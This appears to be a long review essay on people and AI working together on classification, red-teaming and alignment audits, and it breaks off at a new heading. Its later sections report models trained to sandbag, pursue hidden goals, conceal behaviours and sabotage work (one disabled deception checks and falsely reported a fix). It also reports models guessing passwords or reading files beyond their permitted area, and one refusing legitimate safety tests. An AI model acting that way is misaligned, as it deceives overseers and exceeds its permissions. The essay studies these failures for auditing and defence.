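The best independent test of routing comes from three economists. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked online participants to classify statements as true or false, with GPT-4o as the AI. The AI gave each statement a probability x of being true. If x is well calibrated, an AI that decides alone will be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The economists measured V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x. A person should get the statement only if

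V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

Suppose the AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, and people who see this figure are right 88% of the time. The AI should then decide alone. If it gives another statement a 55% chance and people are right 70% of the time, a person should decide. (The accuracy figures for people are invented.)

Agarwal and colleagues used these measurements to design five ways of working, which they tested in a second experiment. They predicted each design's accuracy to within 1.6 points. The best design left the confident cases to the AI and sent the uncertain ones to people, and it significantly outperformed the AI alone. Showing people the AI's probability on those uncertain cases added almost nothing, which makes sense, since a probability near 50% contains little information.

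When people had to decide every case, seeing the AI's probability helped. A three-level signal, such as "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true", worked about as well as the exact number. But people gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, found over-reliance. A bare probability may be less persuasive than a verdict with written reasons.

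In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues used their earlier measurements of people, without running a new experiment, to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best design would still send a substantial, though much smaller, share of cases to people, but it would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because the statements that confuse a stronger AI may also be harder for people.

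Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, independently tested showing people sources without a verdict. Participants checked facts that an AI had supposedly taken from news articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place. The researchers had planted errors in about 30% of the facts. One group had the full article, another saw three passages picked by a keyword search, and the last read an AI's explanation of the answer.

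People with the passages or the explanations judged the facts faster than people with the full article. Those with the passages were about as accurate as those with the article, but those with the explanations caught fewer errors. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may still be better for complicated answers. The explanations may have been more misleading than usual, because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones.

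### Skilled players and medical experts

More skilled people can sometimes benefit more from an AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) ran trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players, who formed nine teams and chose from 16 AI agents. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

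The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent's were right 59.4% of the time. The teams reached 81.7%, more than the 77.6% that someone would have reached by always knowing which of the two agents to trust. In 5.5% of cases, the teams found the right answer although neither the players nor the agents had it at first. The question writers had targeted known weaknesses of people and AI, which gave teams an unusually good chance of success. The agents also used models from 2025 and earlier.

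Confidence was a poor guide here too, as players who relied on the agents' confidence scores to choose an answer were right only 52.3% of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped them more. Players also got better at choosing between agents that disagreed, whereas the AI's help had become less useful to the DeepMind raters with practice. The players soon learned from the game which agents to trust.

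The players could also do some routing themselves. In another part of the game, agents could answer without consulting anyone, but a team could stop an agent from doing this. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have if they had never stopped an agent. Together, the teams gained 79% of what they would have gained with perfect foresight. But 73% of their decisions to stop an agent came later than ideal, often after it had lost them points.

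Some medical studies have tested real experts working with AI, though not people checking a chatbot. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists used an AI to find brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Together, they typically identified individual awakenings no better than the AI alone, but they often did better on the total counts that matter for diagnosis, especially when the specialists used the AI to review their own scoring.

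In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts reviewed a model's decisions about data from clinical trial plans. They overturned 5 of the 40 decisions in which the model was least confident and none of 24 others picked at random. The model's low confidence may have helped them find errors, but the numbers are too small to be sure. The study didn't score the experts working alone, so it can't show complementarity.

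Confidence may be less reliable when an AI judges the quality of medical advice. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges and clinical specialists compared the same pairs of AI-written answers. The AI judges generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about how the others ranked, and they reported larger differences between systems. GPT-5.5 also favoured its own answers. The correlation between its rankings and the specialists' was −0.2, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Combining several AI judges raised it only to −0.07. A router that accepted these judges' verdicts whenever their confidence was high could keep specialists from seeing answers they would have marked down.

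## User studies of audits and red-teaming with AI help

In most of the experiments so far, people were given something to check, such as a fact, a summary or a piece of code. Auditors and red-teamers start with only the target system and have to invent inputs that might make it fail. They can miss a fault by misjudging a bad reply or by never sending an input that would reveal the fault. Their results therefore depend on both accurate judgement and coverage, meaning how many different kinds of input they try.

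The usual measure, *attack success rate*, is the share of test prompts that produce the failure the tester is looking for. It is a poor measure of coverage. Suppose one tester sends 100 versions of a question that has caused trouble before, and 90 of them work. That tester has a success rate of 90% but has found only one fault. Another who sends 100 unrelated questions and finds ten separate faults has a rate of 10%.

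### Steering a model that proposes tests

AdaTest, a tool from 2022, uses a language model to invent some of the tests. The user starts with a few tests, and the model proposes similar ones. The user discards those that make no sense, marks whether the AI system being tested passed or failed the rest, and sorts them into topics. The model then adapts its next suggestions to these labels and to that system's behaviour. But users had no direct way to request a particular kind of test, and they often couldn't tell what the model treated as "similar".

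*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes AdaTest++, a version of AdaTest that gave users more control. Users could ask in plain words for the tests they wanted, such as sentences about friendship. A tree of topics showed how many tests had passed and failed in each, and users could label doubtful cases "Not sure" to set them aside for later.

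The researchers also observed six experts on algorithmic harm as they worked, and turned their strategies into fill-in-the-blank requests. Some experts started from known model weaknesses, such as trouble with negation. Others guessed a rule from a single failure and tested it. When a sentiment classifier rated "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, one expert guessed that it would rate any sentence with a cheerful first half as positive.

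Six employees of a technology company used AdaTest++ for 30 minutes each. Three looked for bias in a commercial sentiment classifier, and three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot built on GPT-3. They found an average of 0.83 failures per minute. Model-written tests accounted for 80% of the failures in the classifier and 64% of those in the bot. The model-written tests for the bot also came from GPT-3, so a model can help expose its own errors when a person judges the answers.

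Users of the original AdaTest found between 0.6 and 2 failures per minute in earlier studies, but with an easier set-up. The study by Rastogi and colleagues had no control group, and each user decided what counted as a failure. Some failures are clear, such as the classifier rating "He was born into a wealthy family" as positive and the same sentence with "poor" in place of "wealthy" as negative, but others are debatable, such as the bot's statement that the best band is probably Radiohead.

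Confirmation bias also affected the tests people chose. One user asked for sentences that showed bias against Mormons, but not for neutral sentences about them, so the results couldn't show whether mentioning Mormons changed the rating. Two others saved only the arithmetic questions that the bot got wrong, which left it unclear whether the bot always failed at arithmetic or only occasionally.

### How HAAC divides an audit

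AdaTest++ mainly helps with inventing and organising tests. Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), a workflow that Park and colleagues published in September 2026, covers the whole audit in three phases and uses four AI agents.

| Phase | Task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Think up and choose a test | Person, with suggestions from the Scenario Generator |
| Investigate | Read the reply and decide what to do next | Person alone |
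| Deliberate | Decide whether the target failed | Person, with flags from the Detector |
| Deliberate | Write the report | Person, with a draft from the Report Generator |
| Interpret | Group the findings of many audits | Synthesizer alone |
| Interpret | Decide which failures matter | The company's practitioners alone |

The Scenario Generator offers three messages at a time, each with a reason it might expose a fault. When the auditor ends the chat, the Detector analyses the full conversation and identifies the main failure type, the turn where it occurred and a risk level. Park and colleagues included this step because a harmful sentence is easy to overlook in an otherwise reasonable reply. They left the final decision to the auditor because they consider models unreliable at judging harm in context.

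The Synthesizer sorts completed audits by attack strategy, failure type and product category. Its dashboard includes unsuccessful attempts, so that practitioners can see how often auditors tested for a failure and how often they found it. The dashboard also shows both verdicts when the auditor and the Detector disagreed.

Park and colleagues based this division on earlier research and on 15 meetings with three practitioners. They tested it only as a whole, so their results can't show whether a different division would work better.

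### What 71 students found

In the first of two studies, 71 students from one university course tested a simulated shopping assistant. Most had never done any red-teaming. Each student spent 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI tools: the Scenario Generator, Detector and Report Generator. About half used the AI tools first, so practice should not have favoured either condition.

| | Without AI | With AI |
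|---|---|---|
| Test messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Counted as successful | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Failure types per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Messages whose result the student rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

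The rise in the average success rate was statistically significant. The rate rose for 30 students, fell for six, and was zero in both conditions for the other 35. Students sent more messages with AI help, but this explains little of the increase in successes, because 310 messages at the unassisted success rate would have produced about 14 successes instead of 51.

Students sent 25% more messages with the AI's help, which may explain much of the improvement in coverage. The number of strategies each student tried rose by 32%, and the number of product categories by 24%. The small rise in failure types was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

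As a group, the students tried every strategy and looked for every type of failure even without help, so the AI added no new kinds of strategy or failure. But it spread the strategies more evenly among the students. The median strategy had 10 users without the AI and between 21 and 22 with it. This would matter more to a small team than to a class of 71. Among five students picked at random, the chance that at least one had tried the median strategy would be about 54% without the AI and 84% with it.

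### Suggestions as inspiration and as templates

In the AI condition, 33 students sent only suggested messages, 21 sent only their own and 17 mixed the two. In a later survey, 24 said the suggestions led them to consider attacks they might not have imagined. Ten said their own messages were more creative or effective, and six described being anchored by the suggestions. One of the six noticed that their own messages had begun to follow the style of the suggestions.

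*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) found more evidence that AI can give testers new ideas. Eleven industry practitioners wrote descriptions of imaginary users, and an AI used these to rewrite test prompts. The AI's suggestions encouraged the practitioners to try directions they would not have thought of, even when they didn't follow the suggestions closely. They were more reluctant to escalate to harmful content when they wrote the descriptions in the first person. This evidence is not fully independent of HAAC, because three of the researchers worked on both.

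Neither study shows whether suggestions make different auditors' tests more alike over time. In the AdaTest++ study, users created 27 topics of their own and only two overlapped, partly because the users were working on two different tasks. If everyone started from the same model's suggestions, adding more auditors might not widen coverage as much.

### Who decided that an attack had succeeded

The success rates in the HAAC study depend on the auditors' own verdicts, which the AI helped to shape. The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted tests. Students chose the same failure type as the Detector in 96% of the flagged tests and the same severity in 81%. They also submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged.

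Park and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, read each student's reflections and final report and extract whether the student thought the attack had succeeded. No expert judged the conversations independently. When a student submitted an unedited draft, the "human" verdict was based partly on text written by the Report Generator, which had already received the Detector's verdict. The Report Generator was also instructed to name the type of failure that had occurred, and GPT-5.2's instructions listed similar wording as a sign that the attack had succeeded.

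Even so, only 51 tests counted as successful, so at most 19% of the Detector's flags led to a recorded success. Either most of the flags were false alarms, or the count of successes left out many real failures. Some students complained that the Detector flagged harmless replies, while others said it caught problems they would have missed. The Detector may also have shared blind spots with the shopping assistant, since both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

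Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula that shows how much such judgements can matter:

measured success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real failures the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of acceptable replies the judge wrongly counts as failures. Suppose 10% of attacks succeed in both conditions. If students working alone recognise 40% of these and raise no false alarms, their measured rate is 4%. If students with the AI recognise 90% but also wrongly count 6% of the acceptable replies, their measured rate is 9% + 5.4% = 14.4%. These invented figures nearly reproduce the study's averages, even though the attacks are no better with the AI.

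With the AI's help, students in this example would recognise more than twice as many real failures, but more than a third of the successes they reported would be false.

Messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 4.4% of the time in the condition without AI and 12.9% in the condition with it. Students may have learned from the suggestions they saw, or the Detector may have changed what they counted as a success. Students who chose to write their own messages when suggestions were available may also have been better at writing them. Park and colleagues recommend that future studies have experts judge the conversations without knowing which condition they came from.

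### What practitioners wanted before acting

In the second study, Park and colleagues interviewed four AI evaluation practitioners who worked at or with one e-commerce platform. Each tried a revised version of HAAC that supported longer conversations, and used the dashboard to explore the students' findings.

All four first wanted to know how often attacks had succeeded, where, and how serious the failures were. They disagreed about what to look at next. One would escalate privacy, fairness and policy failures however rare they were. Another started with the most common type of failure and asked whether the model was at fault or the product lacked a moderation filter. A third put severity before frequency. The fourth asked who had taken part in the audit and what the broad label "safety" covered.

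Practitioners also wanted to be able to repeat a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix. This requires a record of the whole conversation and its context, not just a summary of the failure. One practitioner expected to use HAAC during beta testing to see whether a chatbot was getting better or worse.

Finally, they wanted to evaluate the auditing agents. They asked when someone had last updated the attack strategies and why the Scenario Generator had proposed a particular message. One worried that the Scenario Generator's messages would become too similar. Another described their job as managing "the red teaming agents". Park and colleagues therefore recommend recording which versions of the agents took part in each audit. Otherwise, a company might credit a fix for a drop in failures that was due to a change in the Detector.

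In these interviews, four people said what they would need, but none of them had to decide whether to delay a product because of a finding.

### Assisted and automated red-teaming

In the HAAC study, the agents never audited the shopping assistant by themselves, so the study could show augmentation but not complementarity. The messages the agents suggested succeeded 19.1% of the time, slightly more than the 16.5% for all messages in the AI condition, so an agent that sent its own suggestions might have done as well as the team. This is weak evidence, because students chose which suggestions to send and judged the replies.

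In the largest comparison, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges hosted by their security firm, Dreadnode. Users tried to make a protected model do something it was supposed to refuse, such as reveal a secret, and software confirmed each success. People who worked only by hand solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried, those who combined manual work with automation solved 63.1%, and those who used only automation solved 76.9%.

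Users chose their own methods, so the comparison does not show that people make automation worse. Those who automated may have been more skilled. Some of those who combined manual and automated attempts may have turned to automation only after failing by hand, which would mean they faced harder challenges. "Automation" here also means sending attempts through a program, even if a person designed the attack.

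Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. As Chouldechova and colleagues explain, if each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, this chance is about 8% for 8 attempts and 99% for 472. Automated sessions could therefore succeed far more often even if each attempt were no better than a person's.

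Success rates also depend heavily on what researchers count. In Mulla and colleagues' data, about 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no standard definition of success. Some tests count harmless replies as failures by the model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a widely cited set of "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

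People can also contribute strategies to a system that then runs without them. In one test of *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), the attack success rate was 75% with strategies devised by people, 78% with those devised by an AI agent, and 82% with both (the paper's text gives 86% for the combination). This suggests that people and AI have somewhat different ideas, although the improvement might have come simply from having more strategies. PersonaTeaming also has an automated version, which achieved a higher success rate than an earlier automated method without making the prompts less varied. Deng and colleagues did not compare it with practitioners using the assisted version.

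Automation's clearest advantage is speed. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a Dreadnode demonstration in which one operator set goals in plain language and an agent carried out 674 attacks in about three hours. That is roughly 225 an hour, while the students using HAAC each managed about 22, though they also had to write reports. The success rates, 85% for Dreadnode's agent and 16.5% for the students, can't be compared because the targets and judges were different. In Dreadnode's demonstration, the same AI model ran the attacks and judged the results.

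With so many attacks, the person mainly has to decide which findings are real and important. Help Net Security describes a dashboard with 232 critical findings. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than 19 hours, several times as long as the attacks took. If the person accepts the findings as readily as the students accepted their drafts, the extra speed mostly produces more unverified claims.

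### What skilled people might add

The students were novices, and experts might benefit from AI in different ways. In the AdaTest++ study, users with more experience of AI found more failures in the question-answering bot, but not in the sentiment classifier. This is only suggestive, because there were three people per task. A developer of Dreadnode's agent told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better with unfamiliar kinds of attack and in situations that depend heavily on context, but acknowledged that nobody had formally compared the agent with experts.

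Automated systems can also leave gaps that a person has to notice. Dreadnode's developers found that the model behind an agent sometimes refused to plan legitimate safety tests because it treated the goal as harmful. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no single company's team has all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist expertise that testing requires. Microsoft has funded 18 university labs on six continents and is recruiting outside specialists, but it gives no figures on how many additional faults these labs and specialists find.

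Even when an agent runs every test, people usually write its instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some named no particular risk, while others defined many categories of harm.

The researchers then took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers and adapted them to three kinds of harm, each described at three levels of detail. An AI attacker used the resulting 45 versions to launch 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that named a harm very broadly or very precisely led to higher success rates than those in between. Success rates were also higher when instructions included examples, and lower when they defined the harm. The effects of examples and definitions are less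 certain, because the researchers did not vary them separately from the rest of the five original texts.

Instructions can also affect which faults an audit finds. An agent told to look only for physical harm may run thousands of tests without checking whether a shopping assistant treats customers differently by race. Feffer and colleagues therefore want organisations to publish their instructions along with their success rates.

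## Audits of models with deliberately hidden behaviours

Nobody can tell how many faults the students missed when they tested the shopping assistant, because the total is unknown. In an *auditing game*, one group of researchers trains a particular behaviour into a model, and a second group, who aren't told what the behaviour is, investigate the model and try to identify it. Because the first group knows the answer, it can tell whether the auditors found the behaviour, missed it or reported something else.

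Planting a hidden behaviour in a model tests auditors in the same way that planting a bug in code tests reviewers, but auditors have more to search. A code reviewer can read the whole program, whereas a trained behaviour may appear only in certain conversations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained one model to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and to treat everyone else normally, so an auditor who never mentions Anthropic would see nothing unusual.

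### Games with human auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic proposed auditing games as a way to validate audits. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal that involved reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the goal. Four teams are too few to show how often such audits succeed, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. One failure is also weak evidence about which tools or skills a team needs.

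*Sandbagging* means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a "red team" of three or four people trained some models to sandbag on certain tests, and a "blue team" of the same size had to work out which models did so and on which tests. To win outright, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every model that sandbagged and at most 50% to every other model. A referee also had to rate the legibility of the team's evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7.

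These rules count both missed faults and false alarms. They also require evidence that someone else can follow, which matters in a real audit because the auditor usually has to persuade whoever decides on the release. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors who could only send inputs and read outputs had too little information to identify the sandbagging models.

### Agents that audit by themselves

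Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, gives three reasons for replacing the human auditors in auditing games with AI agents: people can't replay a game once they know the answer, they vary in skill, and recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful result is nearly impossible. Agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. They could also take over some of the work in real audits, which take researchers a lot of time.

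The first of Anthropic's three agents, the investigator, played the same game as the four human teams. It could chat with the target, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. In one run, it found signs in the internal activity that the target recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by testing. A single investigator found the hidden goal in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to keep pursuing its first ideas, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

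More attempts alone could produce a rise of that size, since four independent attempts would include at least one success 43% of the time. But the agent that combines the findings still has to recognise the right one among the wrong ones, just as a person has to pick out the real problems among those a critic flags.

The investigator's 42% is hard to compare with the human teams' three out of four. The human figure is very uncertain, and the investigator's score may be too high because Anthropic had also used this game while developing it. The agents also sometimes failed differently from people, losing track of what they had learned during a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a person.

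The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has specified. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with the target in parallel to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. This result therefore depends partly on the reviewer, and we can't tell how much the agent added without a comparison with people working alone.

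### What helps an agent find a planted behaviour

*AuditBench* tests auditing tools on many models instead of one. Its 14 planted behaviours include flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They also trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, again in two ways, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. All the main results come from versions of one freely downloadable model, Llama 3.3 70B.

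The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and at the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An AI judge counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

The agent could always chat with the target, and the researchers usually added one other tool. *Text completion* has the target continue raw text outside the chat format, *user sampling* has it write what a user might say next, and *prefilling* lets the agent supply the first words of the target's answer. In some versions, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the tool, ran them and gave the agent the results.

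| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Earlier conversations by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

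User sampling, which has the target write the user's side of the conversation, worked well on the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. The target generated users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the target treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it, but rarely found it with chat alone.

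Tools that examine a model's internal activity were less useful overall, but they sometimes made a large difference. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone discussed specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a tool that translates internal activity into readable topics, the agent found it in 8 of 16, because topics such as AI governance showed it where to look. With each of two tools that used a helper model, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16.

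In the earlier game with the hidden goal, by contrast, Anthropic found that examining internal activity and searching the training data were key to success. The agents in *AuditBench* could not search the training data and had different targets, so neither result settles which tools an auditor should have. It matters whether chat and clever prompts are enough, because an outside auditor usually has less access than a company's own staff.

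### Why good evidence may not lead to an answer

Sheshadri and colleagues first checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Some tools passed this check but did not help when the agent had to use them. The researchers call this problem the "tool-to-agent gap".

In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried the tool. When agents had prefilling, they often started the target's answer with words it would probably have used anyway.

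Tools could also distract the auditing agents. Some agents received summaries of conversations that another auditing agent, Petri, had held with the target. They questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. They found the target's tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone, but found its strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study narrowed their search in much the same way when they started from GPT-4's code review.

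Finally, agents misread good evidence. The summaries for one model described its enthusiasm growing during a conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but agents mistook it for ordinary flattery. Another model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems. One tool pointed to programming competitions, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. A person might have drawn the right conclusion from the same evidence, but *AuditBench* did not test people.

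The scoring also did not penalise wrong guesses. An agent with one right answer and nine wrong ones counted as successful, although anyone using its report would have had to investigate all ten. Some guesses marked wrong may have correctly described quirks that Llama had before the researchers trained it. A stronger agent would probably do better on both counts, and the researchers expect the tool-to-agent gap to narrow as agents improve.

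### One person and one agent against three saboteurs

An experiment at Anthropic comes closest to a direct test of a human-AI auditing team. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions had no such training. One saboteur, when asked to repair a crashing system that monitored AI models for deception, disabled the deception checks and reported that the system was fixed.

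An auditing agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models, starting from about 700 sets of instructions, and scored each conversation for various kinds of bad behaviour. It also wrote a summary report on each model. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He would have had only about three and a half seconds per transcript if he had read them all, so he read a selection of those with the highest scores.

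Bowman identified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% sure that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company, and less than 50% sure about each of the others. Only the saboteur trained to do as much damage as possible was clearly identifiable from the agent's reports and average scores.

The agent had nearly always noticed the sabotage in individual conversations, but the evidence disappeared when it summarised thousands of them. For example, if 20 of 2,100 conversations score 9 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is only about 2.07. All five models also misbehaved in vague and erratic ways, which made such a small difference even harder to see. Bowman found many of the clearest examples by sorting the transcripts by a score for bizarre behaviour.

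This is good evidence that the team did better than the agent's own summary. The person chose which transcripts to open and recognised that a few were decisive. A second AI might also manage this if told to read the highest-scoring transcripts and look for deliberate sabotage, but the experiment didn't test that. Treutlein and colleagues also point out that all three saboteurs would have been easy to spot from their scores if the innocent models had behaved as well as the Claude models the company sells.

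The experiment had no people-only arm, so it can't show that the team outperformed a person working alone, although one person probably couldn't have produced and read enough conversations in two hours. It also had only one auditor, Bowman, who was very experienced, and the saboteurs did not try to hide what they were doing. He still missed some of the evidence, including a case in which one model stated its plan to sabotage the company. To detect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes, auditors might need to compare average performance over many tasks, which the researchers have not seen their agents do well.

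### How a laboratory audits a model before release

In real audits, people decide what to look for and agents search for it on a large scale. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method, describes about 1,150 scenarios that people wrote and 2,300 sessions based on them. An investigator model plays the users and supplies fake results from tools such as a file search. A separate judge model scores the audited model on about 30 aspects of its behaviour, from honesty to signs that it might obstruct testing. In a related project on AI agents that do serious harm in simulated workplaces, researchers at Anthropic also thought up the scenarios and used Petri to run them.

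Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that experts read hundreds of transcripts. Their work took many person-days. The company generated tens of thousands of transcripts for its tests and had models screen many more from training and internal use.

One important finding needed both close reading and large-scale testing. Early in the model's training, staff reading transcripts noticed that some tasks rewarded destructive actions. In a few tasks, the model had to use a computer with a login screen but had no password. It could earn the reward by guessing common passwords or, in extreme cases, by creating new access keys. Automated monitoring had trouble with such cases because classifiers often fail to distinguish cheating from other unusual actions in complicated computer environments.

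Reading the transcripts showed that the problem existed, but not how far it had spread. Staff therefore built a separate test from computer environments that had not caused the problem in training. Every Claude model they tested tried to guess the password every time, and Mythos 5.1 took more extreme measures in about 20% of attempts. Staff then audited all the computer-use tasks and found that around half encouraged cheating or made it possible. Anthropic removed those tasks from future training until it could improve them.

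An earlier check had missed these faults, partly because the models that tested the tasks were older and less capable than the one that later trained on them. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more of the loopholes when they have much more computing time and better instructions. This is a practical problem for any team that uses an AI to check a stronger one, because a person who relies on the weaker AI's findings to decide where to look will miss the same faults.

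The company also used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge to estimate how often models cheated and got rewarded for it during training on a large set of coding tasks. It estimated a rate of about 0.06% of attempts for Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. If the judge wrongly flagged one honest attempt in 2,000, or 0.05%, false alarms would account for most of the 0.06%. The comparison between models could still hold if the judge made such mistakes equally often for each.

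### Faults that outsiders found

The system card acknowledges that outside evaluators caught several recent incidents that the company's own tests had missed. In one, an outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside the restricted area it was supposed to work in. This happened once in thousands of trials. The partner then searched older records and found that an earlier model, Fable 5, had done the same thing in the same test.

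Anthropic's staff judged the incident minor, because the model did not hide what it had done or change anything outside the test. Other incidents, in tests of the models' hacking skills, had made the company less certain of its assessments. It has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". An agent can supply evidence for such a judgement, but people at the company decide how much weight to give it, and they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

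Outside evaluators can help because they write different tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit has few scenarios with several AI agents working together or with very long tasks. Other behaviours may be too rare to show up in any feasible number of tests. If a model does something in one conversation in 10,000, 2,300 ordinary conversations have about a 21% chance of showing it at least once. Evaluators can improve the odds with scenarios that provoke the behaviour, but only if they think of those scenarios.

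Anthropic also had an AI check the human-led report. Claude Mythos 5, which had access to many internal discussions, compared a near-final draft of the alignment section with what staff had said in them. It found the draft accurate but objected to some omissions. For example, the draft did not individually describe two observations that staff had grouped with the incident involving the restricted files. Readers learned of this omission only because Anthropic published the review. The company replied that it needed outside partners' permission to describe the two observations and considered them less concerning.

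This kind of check takes few resources and could catch a report that leaves out bad news. But the reviewer came from the same company and model family as the target. The system card also reports that Mythos 5.1 judges transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

An auditor who finds planted behaviours may still miss accidental faults, which may be harder to find. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal activity in ways that tools can detect, whereas an accidental fault may be more spread out. Someone also had to describe the planted behaviour to train it in, so the auditor can find it by guessing a neat description. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, the saboteur models misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to catch them.

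Planted behaviours may also be harder to find than natural ones. The *AuditBench* models were specially trained not to admit to their planted behaviours, and few accidental faults would come with such training. A person noticed the password guessing in Anthropic's training tasks, which was not hidden, by reading ordinary transcripts.

How a behaviour is planted has a large effect on the results. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. That 29-point gap is larger than the gain from the best tool. On the hardest type, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and most made the agent do worse. Success on one kind of planted model is therefore weak evidence of how an auditor would do on a real one, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds.

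Newer models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested, a difficulty that planted behaviours don't capture well. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the latest Claude models, released in November, voice this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company therefore also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts from use within the company, outside testers and tools that examine the models' internal activity.

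None of these studies compares people alone, agents alone and mixed teams on the same models. In the game with the hidden goal, human teams and, later, agents audited the model, but never together. Treutlein and colleagues tested an agent alone and a person working with an agent. Almost all of the work comes from Anthropic or researchers connected with it, who are testing methods the company itself uses. *AuditBench* could make a full comparison easier, because its models are public and a person who has learned one hidden behaviour can still look for the other 13. Researchers could have each expert audit some models alone and others with an agent, and run the agent by itself on all of them.

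## What newsrooms have tried

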